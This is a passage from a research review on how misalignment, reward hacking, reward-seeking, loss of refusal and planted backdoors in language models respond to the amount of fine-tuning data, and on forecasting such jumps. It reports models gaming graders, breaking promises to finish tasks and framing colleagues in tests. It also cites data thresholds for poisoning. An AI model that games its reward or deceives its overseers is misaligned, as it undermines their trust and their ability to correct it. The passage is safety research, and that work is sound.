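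In one version, the prompt described the flaws but told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to hack in most runs. In another, the prompt didn't mention the flaws, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Misalignment followed much less reliably. The table shows the four Olmo runs in the second version.

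| Model and seed | Average misalignment rate | Rate on the "Frame Colleague" test |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

One test accounted for most of the increase in misalignment, and its results varied widely between seeds. Other parts of the training may also have caused some of it. Olmo 7B became slightly more misaligned even when Golechha and colleagues removed the scoring flaws. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B became more misaligned after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect.

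The replication provides little evidence about how closely hacking and misalignment rise together during a run. Golechha and colleagues measured misalignment throughout training in only one run. In the others, they tested a single version of the model from just after hacking peaked. Those tests can show that a model is misaligned after it learns to hack, but not whether the misalignment appeared suddenly together with the hacking, grew slowly or was already there.

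### Reward-seeking at four stages of one run

A model can score well because it does what its developers want, or because it works out what the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured the second tendency, called reward-seeking, in four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

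The researchers fine-tuned pairs of copies of each model version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then wrote code in different styles, the difference showed whose preference the model followed.

On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents described conflicts between users and developers, or between either group and a fictional law, the results changed much less over the run. This makes it less likely that the later versions were simply better at learning from documents.

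Reward-seeking appeared to rise gradually across the four versions. The rise was nearly steady on two of the four tests that Højmark and colleagues examined most closely, and smaller and less consistent on the other two. But with only four versions to compare, a sudden change between two neighbouring ones could look much the same.

Another experiment tested whether the model would break an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task:

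| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, but only two versions were tested, so how it grew between them is unknown. Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it behave much more honestly, which suggests that its good behaviour depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

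Højmark and colleagues also found stronger reward-seeking in models that others had trained to reward hack. In one test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for a reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. The effect was smaller for Kimi K2.5, where the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

The variety of training tasks may matter as well as the length of training. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking is more likely to become dominant when training is more diverse, because the same strategy works across many tasks. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training must be for this to happen, and there is a fairly clear boundary between the conditions where reward-seeking becomes dominant and those where it does not. Researchers would need to compare separate runs with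 different numbers of training environments to look for this boundary in real models.

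## Safety-relevant behaviours under supervised fine-tuning: how they respond to the amount of data

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned, weaken its refusals, or teach it a behaviour that appears only after a particular cue. Fairly small datasets can be enough for each of these, but few experiments vary the number of examples finely enough to tell a gradual change from a jump.

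### Emergent misalignment and the size of the dataset

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

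The measured rate of misalignment depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also trained models on as few as 500 different examples, repeated to keep the number of training steps the same. These models were less misaligned than those trained on all 6,000, so the variety of the data matters as well as the length of training, but they tested too few dataset sizes to show the shape of the curve relating misalignment to the amount of data.

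Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) come closest to a data scaling curve in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned the pretrained model OLMo 3 7B on up to 5,900 examples of bad careers advice, with 12 seeds for each condition. Another model judged its answers to 44 questions on other subjects. After training on the full dataset, about 45% of the answers were misaligned. A random 5% of the examples (295) produced about the same rate or a slightly higher one, while 1% (59) produced little misalignment.

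Nearly all of the rise therefore happened between 59 and 295 examples. It could be a jump or a steady climb, because the results don't include any dataset size in between. Training length also changed with dataset size, so the smallest runs may have failed because they barely trained. With one pass through the data and 16 examples per step, 59 examples make only four steps, and the learning rate was set to increase over the first ten.

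Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence on misalignment by comparing the weight change it causes with the change that makes misaligned answers more likely. They then trained on only the most or least influential 1% of examples, repeating them to keep the number of steps constant. The most influential 1% reproduced most of the misalignment caused by the full dataset, while the least influential 1% caused very little. About 59 well-chosen examples can therefore be enough if training lasts long enough.

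The choice of examples mattered at larger sizes too. When the researchers divided the data into tenths by influence, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20 percentage points below to about 20 points above the rate for a random tenth. The influence rankings also differed between models. A developer who finds a "safe" number of bad examples for one model and dataset can't assume it will hold for another.

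### The number of bad examples and their share

Other experiments keep the size of the dataset fixed and change the share of bad examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only when 75% of the examples were incorrect, and the effect was mild.

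| Bad examples | Correct examples | Model and subject | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | OLMo 3 7B, careers advice | Little |
| 295 | 0 | OLMo 3 7B, careers advice | About the same as with 5,900 |
| 300 | 5,700 | GPT-4o, health advice | None detected |
| 1,500 | 4,500 | GPT-4o, health advice | Present |

About 300 bad examples had a visible effect on their own but not when mixed with 5,700 good ones. The two experiments used different models, subjects and judges, so this comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that good examples counteract bad ones, in which case the outcome would depend on more than the number of bad examples.

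The model changed internally before its answers did. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, and found one that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. With only 5% bad data, the feature was already substantially more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. A score can therefore stay flat while the model is changing, as in the plateaus of small arithmetic models.

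The score can also stay at zero as the share of harmful data grows if the test questions don't elicit the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes. Harmful fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each set, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. None of the models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions mentioned fish or the sea, some answers were misaligned, and the rate rose with the share of harmful recipes.

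Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on five data mixtures, again with 6,000 examples. In finance, health and law, they saw noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. In coding, they saw almost none at any percentage. But in their conclusion they warn of a dramatic loss of safety at 10% wrong data, which contradicts these results, so the study is weak evidence for any particular threshold.

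### Onset during training

Some of the most abrupt changes appear in training curves. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in a single pass of about 40 steps. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, which separates the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning on code.

In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), the two copies behaved about equally well until step 8, after which the insecure copy deteriorated sharply. By then it had seen about 1,000 examples and had already learned 93% of the coding task, as measured by how often it wrote insecure code. Betley and colleagues had compared emergent misalignment to grokking, and the delay is similar, but here the late change affected the model's behaviour on other subjects, not its skill at the task.

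The timing is uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if the two copies showed no statistically significant difference, so a small, gradual decline could have begun earlier. In another large model, Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Of the 12 models, only those two became misaligned with both seeds. Three others became misaligned with one seed, and the other seven with neither.

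By contrast, all 11 models that Paulo and colleagues tested became more misaligned, including one with only a billion parameters. These models were fine-tuned on bad advice rather than insecure code, and Wang and colleagues found that bad advice had a stronger effect. A model that seems resistant to misalignment may therefore be resistant to only one kind of data.

The rise in misalignment looks gradual when plotted against loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment increased roughly logarithmically as loss on the narrow task fell. They also tried different learning-rate schedules on one dataset, but none produced a clearly better-aligned model that had learned the bad advice equally well.

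This doesn't rule out a jump as the number of examples grows, because the loss could fall suddenly, and in some of their runs it dropped quickly before levelling off. It may also help explain the delay in DeepSeek-V3.1. A model can write insecure code almost every time while its loss on that code continues to fall, so a task score near its ceiling doesn't mean the model has stopped learning from the data.

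Nadaf looked even earlier, at the first fine-tuning step of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and measured the difference between the log-probabilities of a misaligned answer and an aligned one to the same question. This difference can change long before the model gives a misaligned answer. The first step on insecure code already shifted it towards misalignment, slightly more than the first step on the same code presented as educational did. Across questions, the size of the first shift correlated at 0.77–0.80 with the shift over the next 375 steps.

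On this continuous measure, the shift begins immediately. But the first step on ordinary, harmless chat caused a larger shift in the same direction than insecure code did, so an early shift is not a reliable sign of bad data. The model's written answers didn't reproduce the original contrast either: 1.8–5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

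### Evidence that the behaviour was already in the model

If a few hundred examples about careers can change what a model says about poisons or politics, the model must have learned much of that behaviour in pretraining. This resembles elicitation, although a small dataset alone doesn't prove that elicitation occurred.

Nadaf gave the model, before fine-tuning, the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity defined a small set of directions, called a persona subspace. Directions found separately for four subjects, including code and medicine, overlapped far more than expected by chance.

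Removing the persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned on bad data raised its misalignment rate to up to 45.4%, with stronger additions producing higher rates. This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something the model already has. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the behaviour spread. All these results come from one model.

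In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern. The paper rejects the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona.

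The direction associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. In one model, removing the direction learned from insecure code made a copy trained on bad medical advice worse. This is hard to reconcile with a single persona explaining every case, but it is compatible with elicitation, because the original model's representations still predicted where the harmful answers would appear.

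Data format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Whether a dataset of a given size appears to be above the threshold could therefore depend on its format.

### A recovery that depended on answer length

If bad behaviour appears quickly, good data might remove it just as quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 steps of four examples each. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well.

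In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how robust such recoveries are. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In one set of runs, they trained it on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. Another set began and ended with safe answers. They ran both orders with a very small adapter (rank 1) and a larger one (rank 32).

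The model was tested regularly on eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold kept nonsensical answers from being counted as misaligned.

Misalignment rose sharply when the model began training on risky answers, then dropped after about 40 safe examples. With the small adapter, the model stayed aligned even when training returned to the risky data. These initial results seemed to suggest that a few dozen safe examples reverse misalignment and protect the model afterwards.

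But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to match and ran the cycles again. They report that the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and that a model trained on safe answers could now become misaligned again. They describe this loss of protection more clearly than how much the recovery slowed.

Longer answers could have this effect in at least two ways. Forty long answers contain more tokens than 40 short ones, so the model has more to learn from. The model may also have learned to write at length, which could change its answers to the test questions whether or not it had become more careful. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that counting examples can mislead when they differ in length. This is a reason to check answer length in other recovery experiments.

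An earlier study of the same kind of fine-tuning had reported that the adapter's weights changed direction sharply when misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues also looked for such a change, comparing the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps before and after. They saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later phases. Instead, the weights changed direction repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. A sudden change in the weights is therefore not a reliable sign of a sudden change in behaviour, at least in this model.

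### Similar rates from harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless data may be enough to produce a low rate of misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two harmless but odd datasets. After training on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art, music and similar subjects, 5.9% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned. After training on 200 harmless answers about animal waste and similar themes, 4.5% were. Another group had reported about 4% for a model trained on insecure code.

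These experiments don't form a data scaling curve, because the content changed along with the number of examples. But they show that a rate of around 5% can come from unusual data in general, perhaps because it erodes earlier safety training. Ordinary good answers seem to have much less effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained control models on correct answers to the same prompts as their bad data, and the control models showed almost no increase in misalignment.

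The rate can also change with the scoring rules. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the rate for the model trained on odd tastes ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 26.9% if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned. About 15% of the answers scored exactly 30, so a tiny shift in the judge's scores could produce an apparent jump.

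A single rate can also hide changes in particular behaviours. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They also asked the models the eight questions that most earlier studies had used. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed substantially in at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of zero on those questions but still increased discrimination.

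Susceptibility varied widely between models, and the two newest were the least affected. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset. It may be more robust, or it may have changed little because its design is unusual and the adapter left a large part of the network untouched. The researchers used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, and they didn't vary the number of examples.

### Loss of refusal

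Fine-tuning can also make a model answer harmful requests that it would have refused before. According to earlier work that Domingues and colleagues review, this can happen after training on a small amount of data, even harmless data, and with low-rank adapters.

Weakening refusals through fine-tuning looks like elicitation because the model usually has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and safety training teaches it when to withhold that knowledge. Fine-tuning only needs to make the model less likely to refuse, not teach it the content of a harmful answer. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which would help explain why a small change can be enough.

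If a model quickly stops refusing requests early in fine-tuning, its refusal rate could be following a gradual curve that is steep at first, or it could have dropped suddenly after a handful of examples. Averaging the refusal rate across requests could also hide sudden changes on individual ones.

Refusal and emergent misalignment also need separate tests, because checking only refusals can miss emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment when they gave their models a standard set of harmful requests, but the same models gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

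### Planted trigger behaviours

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular cue. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the training data. In a 2026 sweep of 161 runs, no run succeeded with fewer than 750 examples, runs often succeeded with about 1,000 or more, and between those numbers the outcome depended on the random seed.

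Of all these safety results, the sweep looks most like the arithmetic experiments, especially Ootani's, where the random seed also determined the outcome near the threshold. A backdoor also usually links a cue to an unrelated response, so the model has to learn the link from the new data, which is closer to teaching than to elicitation. But the resemblance doesn't show that the cause is the same, and larger datasets often involve more training steps.

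The finding about absolute numbers seems to conflict with the experiments in which good examples suppressed emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that the model learns from ordinary good examples how to behave on ordinary prompts, which directly counteracts a broad change in its behaviour. It learns little from them about prompts that contain the cue, so a backdoor stays mostly intact. The recipe experiment fits this explanation, since the harmless recipes prevented misaligned answers to general questions but not to questions about the sea.

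### Whether narrow fine-tuning resembles real training

Most of these experiments train a model on thousands of similar examples, nearly all of them bad. Real developers use broader data and try to remove errors. A model that sees only reckless advice may change in ways that a model trained on a normal mixture would not. Wang and colleagues call their setting artificial. Schreiber and Goldstein describe emergent misalignment as an avoidable product of excessive training. In five of their seven cases, stopping training early avoided detectable misalignment while preserving at least 90% of the model's performance on the task.

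Some evidence conflicts with this. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from real answers to chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most popular answers and one with the most unpopular. Both caused broad misalignment, though the unpopular answers caused more. The misalignment that Anthropic reported after reward hacking also arose without a dataset of bad answers. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one, misalignment increased, so the effect doesn't depend on narrow data.

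The objection is strongest against using these experiments to predict exact numbers. A threshold of 300 examples in a dataset that contains nothing else is weak evidence of what 300 errors scattered through a million good examples would do. The experiments are more useful for showing what can go wrong, especially when someone chooses the data deliberately.

### Early elicitation, thresholds or coarse measurement

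The evidence for early elicitation is strongest for emergent misalignment and loss of refusal. Both can follow from little data and draw on things the model learned before fine-tuning. The most direct support is Nadaf's experiment, in which removing existing directions prevented misalignment. Calculating excess description length for these behaviours would be a useful further test if it scored the misaligned answers as well as the narrow training task.

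Planted triggers provide the best evidence for a threshold like those in algorithmic tasks, and the evidence is weaker for emergent misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little at first and then deteriorated sharply, but the timing varied between seeds in the other consistently affected model, and continuous measures change much earlier. A threshold also does not rule out that fine-tuning elicits a behaviour the model already has, since such a behaviour could still appear suddenly.

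Coarse measurement is the most plausible explanation for the shape of the curve. The best data scaling curve for emergent misalignment has no point between 59 and 295 examples. Many studies use one seed, a few dozen questions or fewer, and a judge whose cut-off can change the rate by half. Better experiments would use closely spaced dataset sizes, many seeds, answers of equal length and a continuous measure alongside the usual rate. They would also vary the number of training steps separately from the number of examples.

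No study appears to compare safety behaviours and arithmetic tasks on the same set of models, so differences between the two kinds of curve could come from the models, the training settings or the scoring instead of the tasks. A fair comparison would fine-tune the same pretrained models on both, with the same dataset sizes and seeds, and measure the probability of chosen answers in each case. It should include both arithmetic the models can already do and arithmetic that is new to them, because a safety behaviour might resemble only one of these.

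## Forecasting studies: whether a jump can be seen coming, and what follows for safety testing

A fitted curve can't locate a sharp break that lies beyond its data, so predicting a jump requires other evidence. Researchers have looked for it in fine-tuned copies of weaker models, in a model's internal state during training, and in runs of smaller models. Some of their forecasts are good, but they mostly concern skills or flaws the researchers already knew how to measure. None predicts how many fine-tuning examples a pretrained model will need before it jumps.

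### Fine-tuning weak models to predict stronger ones

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used models that could only guess on a task to try to predict how capable a later model would have to be to do better than guessing. The later model would get a few worked examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning. They measured capability by pretraining loss, which is lower for more capable models.

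Their method relies on a regularity they found first. If a task is too hard for models above a certain pretraining loss, fine-tuning on the task lets somewhat weaker models start to succeed, and more fine-tuning data extends this to weaker models still. For a fixed amount of data, they describe performance as a flat line followed by a slope:

$$\text{Perf} = A\,\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

$L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the score for guessing, $A$ is the slope, and $E$ is the point of emergence, the loss below which performance starts to improve. They then let $E$ depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

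$$E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

After fitting all the constants together to many fine-tuning runs, they set $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt, which was between five and seven. The resulting $E$ is the forecast. With the invented values $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.8$, the law gives:

| Examples | Pretraining loss at which improvement begins |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.28 |
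| 100 | 2.01 |
| 5 (in the prompt) | 1.83 |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.2 could observe the first two rows directly but would have to extrapolate to the last row.

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. At each dataset size they fine-tuned on two random samples, and they also tried the forecast with only one of the two samples.

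| Benchmark | Error with all the data | Error with sample 1 only | Error with sample 2 only | Furthest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 0.244 | 0.073 | 4.3 times more compute |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.557 | 0.035 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 0.179 | 0.034 | 2.3 times |

The errors are in units of pretraining loss, and the researchers counted any error up to 0.1 as a success. That standard is fairly generous, since the 13-billion-parameter and 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 models differ by 0.1.

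The single-sample results are the most worrying. The forecast failed on three of the four benchmarks with sample 1 alone, but succeeded on all four with sample 2 alone. A developer who had drawn only one sample could not have known whether to trust the forecast. The forecast also depended heavily on the smallest datasets. Leaving out the three smallest sizes raised the error to 0.99 on CommonsenseQA and 1.51 on CoLA.

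They also forecast the point of emergence on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, but nobody could check the forecast. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of the problems without fine-tuning. The law predicted emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty widened the interval to 225 to 830 billion.

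Snell and colleagues leave open why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. On MMLU, a rank-1 adapter moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did, which suggests that fine-tuning elicits ability the model already has. If the forecasting method depends on this, it should work worst for skills that fine-tuning has to teach, because weak models might never score above chance, which would leave no trend to fit.

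The law also implies a threshold in fine-tuning examples, although it was not tested for this purpose. With the invented values above, a model with a loss of 2.2 would show no improvement until about 560 examples. Its score would then climb steadily, so the data scaling curve would bend rather than jump.

### Signals inside the model

Other researchers look for quantities that change before performance does, often called progress measures. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer, trained from random weights, adds modulo 113. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. For each possible answer $c$ to $a + b$, it computes

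$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for a few whole numbers $k$, called key frequencies, and adds up the results. The total is largest for the right answer, because every cosine then equals 1. The main network relied on five key frequencies.

This gave the researchers two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after they remove every frequency except the key ones, so it tracks how well the rule works without the memorised answers. Excluded loss is the loss after they remove only the key frequencies, so it tracks how well the network performs without the rule. Both changed steadily before test accuracy rose sharply at around 10,000 passes through the data. The network had already learned the rule when the jump came, and weight decay was removing what it had memorised.

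Nobody could have used these measures as a warning at the time, because the researchers found the key frequencies by studying the finished network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this problem is typical, because researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it retroactively.

Some newer signals don't require knowledge of the mechanism. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) measured how far apart a network's internal representations of different answers are, relative to the spread among inputs with the same answer. In eight runs on modular multiplication, generalisation came after 4,200 to 5,900 steps, and this ratio crossed a preset level 950 steps earlier on average. The overall size of the weights changed about 450 steps after generalisation, too late to be a warning. A gradient-based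 signal came about 2,000 steps before generalisation with three seeds and after it with the other five.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a similar success on SCAN, a task of translating commands into sequences of actions. A signal based on the shape of the loss around the current weights rose before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked.

Lead times like these mean little without a false-alarm rate. The detector in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) caught 80% of the runs that went on to grok, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also gave an alarm in half of the runs that didn't. If one run in ten grokked, the detector would give 8 correct alarms and 45 false ones in every 100 runs, so only 15% of its alarms would be right.

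### A forecast with false alarms and a blind test

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) set out to measure lead time and false alarms together. The main experiments used two-layer transformers trained from random weights on an invented language with repeated passages. The skill to be forecast was noticing a repetition and continuing it. This skill normally depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token, so Howe raised an alarm when such a head became strong enough.

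In 30 runs that differed only in their seed, the skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, with about 15% of the wait left. A threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well (the correlation was 0.977 for both), but its median lead was only 50 steps. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a signal forecasts the jump, because the signal may only detect the jump as it happens.

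To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could never learn the skill, for example because their training text had no repetition. The alarm did not go off in any of those ten runs. Howe then built a "trap" language, in which looking at the previous token helps even when nothing repeats. There the alarm went off in all ten runs where the skill could not develop. When the alarm also required a small improvement in copying at the same time, there were no false alarms in either language.

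For the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule, including a 300-step forecast window, before training new models. The skill appeared inside the window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new language. But halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the skill's appearance 2.27 times longer, so the rule would have failed. Howe then replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the skill would appear after about 1.19 times as many steps as the alarm. All 5 forecasts from this version were correct at another new learning rate.

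This is the most careful forecast of a jump so far, but it covers one simple skill with a known precursor. It follows the skill over training steps, in small models trained from scratch. A pretrained language model already has attention heads of this kind, so the alarm would give no information about fine-tuning it. Howe also points out that a leading developer usually has only one run of its largest model, with no matching run in which the skill is blocked.

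### Predicting reward hacking and misalignment

Studies that forecast reward hacking are closer to practical fine-tuning because they start from pretrained models. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of reward hacking before a reinforcement learning run begins. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half the model's attempts are hacks. The models wrote code for programming problems, and the scoring had a loophole that let them supply their own tests.

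SimHack tracks the probabilities that an attempt at each problem will be correct, a hack or neither, without simulating the model's weights. The starting probabilities come from the target model's attempts before training. At each simulated step, SimHack draws some attempts at random and then adjusts the probabilities using rules learned from real runs. A successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

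The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used it to predict the results of eight training setups for Qwen3-4B, which is nearly seven times larger. The setups differed in learning rate, order of problems and number of attempts per problem.

| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across setups |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the target setup | 23.5% | 0.67 |

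If hacking typically took over at step 100, an 11.3% error would be about 11 steps. Chance affects onset so much that even five real runs predicted the next five poorly, as the second row shows. SimHack had the advantage of averaging over 100 simulated runs. Both methods had zero error on the setup with the lowest learning rate, possibly because hacking never took over there and the scoring put onset at the final step. Without that setup, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

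A model's initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict onset, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the 50% mark. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that early attempts at tampering can fade before hacking returns. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems, which in real training delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings.

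SimHack's main limitation is that it requires a detector for the hack and reference runs, on the same problems, in which the hack has already occurred. It can therefore estimate when a known kind of cheating will spread, but it can't predict a new kind.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) instead tracks a training run in progress. Its precursor score crossed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained rate of 25%. The score also predicted later hacking among checkpoints that had hacked little so far. But the paper calls the 0.35 level descriptive, so the 40-step lead was measured in runs already observed, not forecast in advance.

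In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict misalignment from supervised fine-tuning data. An AI system reads the dataset and rates how coherently and broadly the data encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combines those ratings with how often each behaviour emerged in earlier runs and how often the target model already showed it. They tested the method on new datasets and on five models stronger than any used to fit it.

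Given one case in which fine-tuning increased a bad behaviour and one in which it didn't, the method gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Leading AI models that made forecasts just from reading a sample of the data scored 48–65%, where 50% is chance. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the method was right 69.7% of the time. That accuracy might be useful for choosing which datasets to inspect, but it is far too low to clear a dataset as safe. The benchmark includes datasets with 10%, 25% and 50% bad examples, but it tests only whether a behaviour will increase, not how many bad examples are needed to increase it.

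### A pilot that finds nothing

Suppose a team wants to know whether fine-tuning could teach a model a dangerous skill. It trains separate copies on 50, 100 and 200 examples and tests each on 200 questions. No copy answers any question correctly. The team now wants to know how a copy trained on 6,400 examples would score.

With no right answers out of 200, the team can be 95% confident that the third copy's true success rate is below about 1.5%. If the failure rate follows a power law and starts at 100% with 50 examples, it can have fallen by at most 1.5% over two doublings. Extending that line gives the second column below. The third column assumes a threshold near 1,000 examples, with a success rate of

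$$\frac{1}{1+(1000/D)^4}$$

| Training examples | Highest success rate under the power law | Success rate with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0.0006% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.16% |
| 400 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 800 | 3.0% | 29% |
| 1,600 | 3.7% | 87% |
| 6,400 | 5.1% | 99.9% |

If performance follows a power law, the team could reasonably conclude from the pilot that the skill is out of reach, but if there is a threshold, the same pilot would come just before a jump to near-perfect performance.

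The pilot barely distinguishes this threshold from a model that can never learn the skill. Even if the threshold exists, all three copies would score zero about 71% of the time. A team that began with even odds between the two should still give the threshold a 42% chance after seeing three zeros. One more run, with 400 examples, would be far more informative, because if the threshold exists, that run would produce at least one right answer more than 99% of the time. If the threshold were at 10,000 examples, the run would probably produce no right answers either.

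The team could also record the probability that the model gives to the right answer. In this example, the success rate rises about sixteenfold with each doubling, from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 626. If the recorded probability rises in the same way, the team could see the trend even while every score is zero. But a model that lacks an essential component, or that can more easily memorise its examples, may show no such trend on new questions.

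### When fine-tuning gives an upper bound

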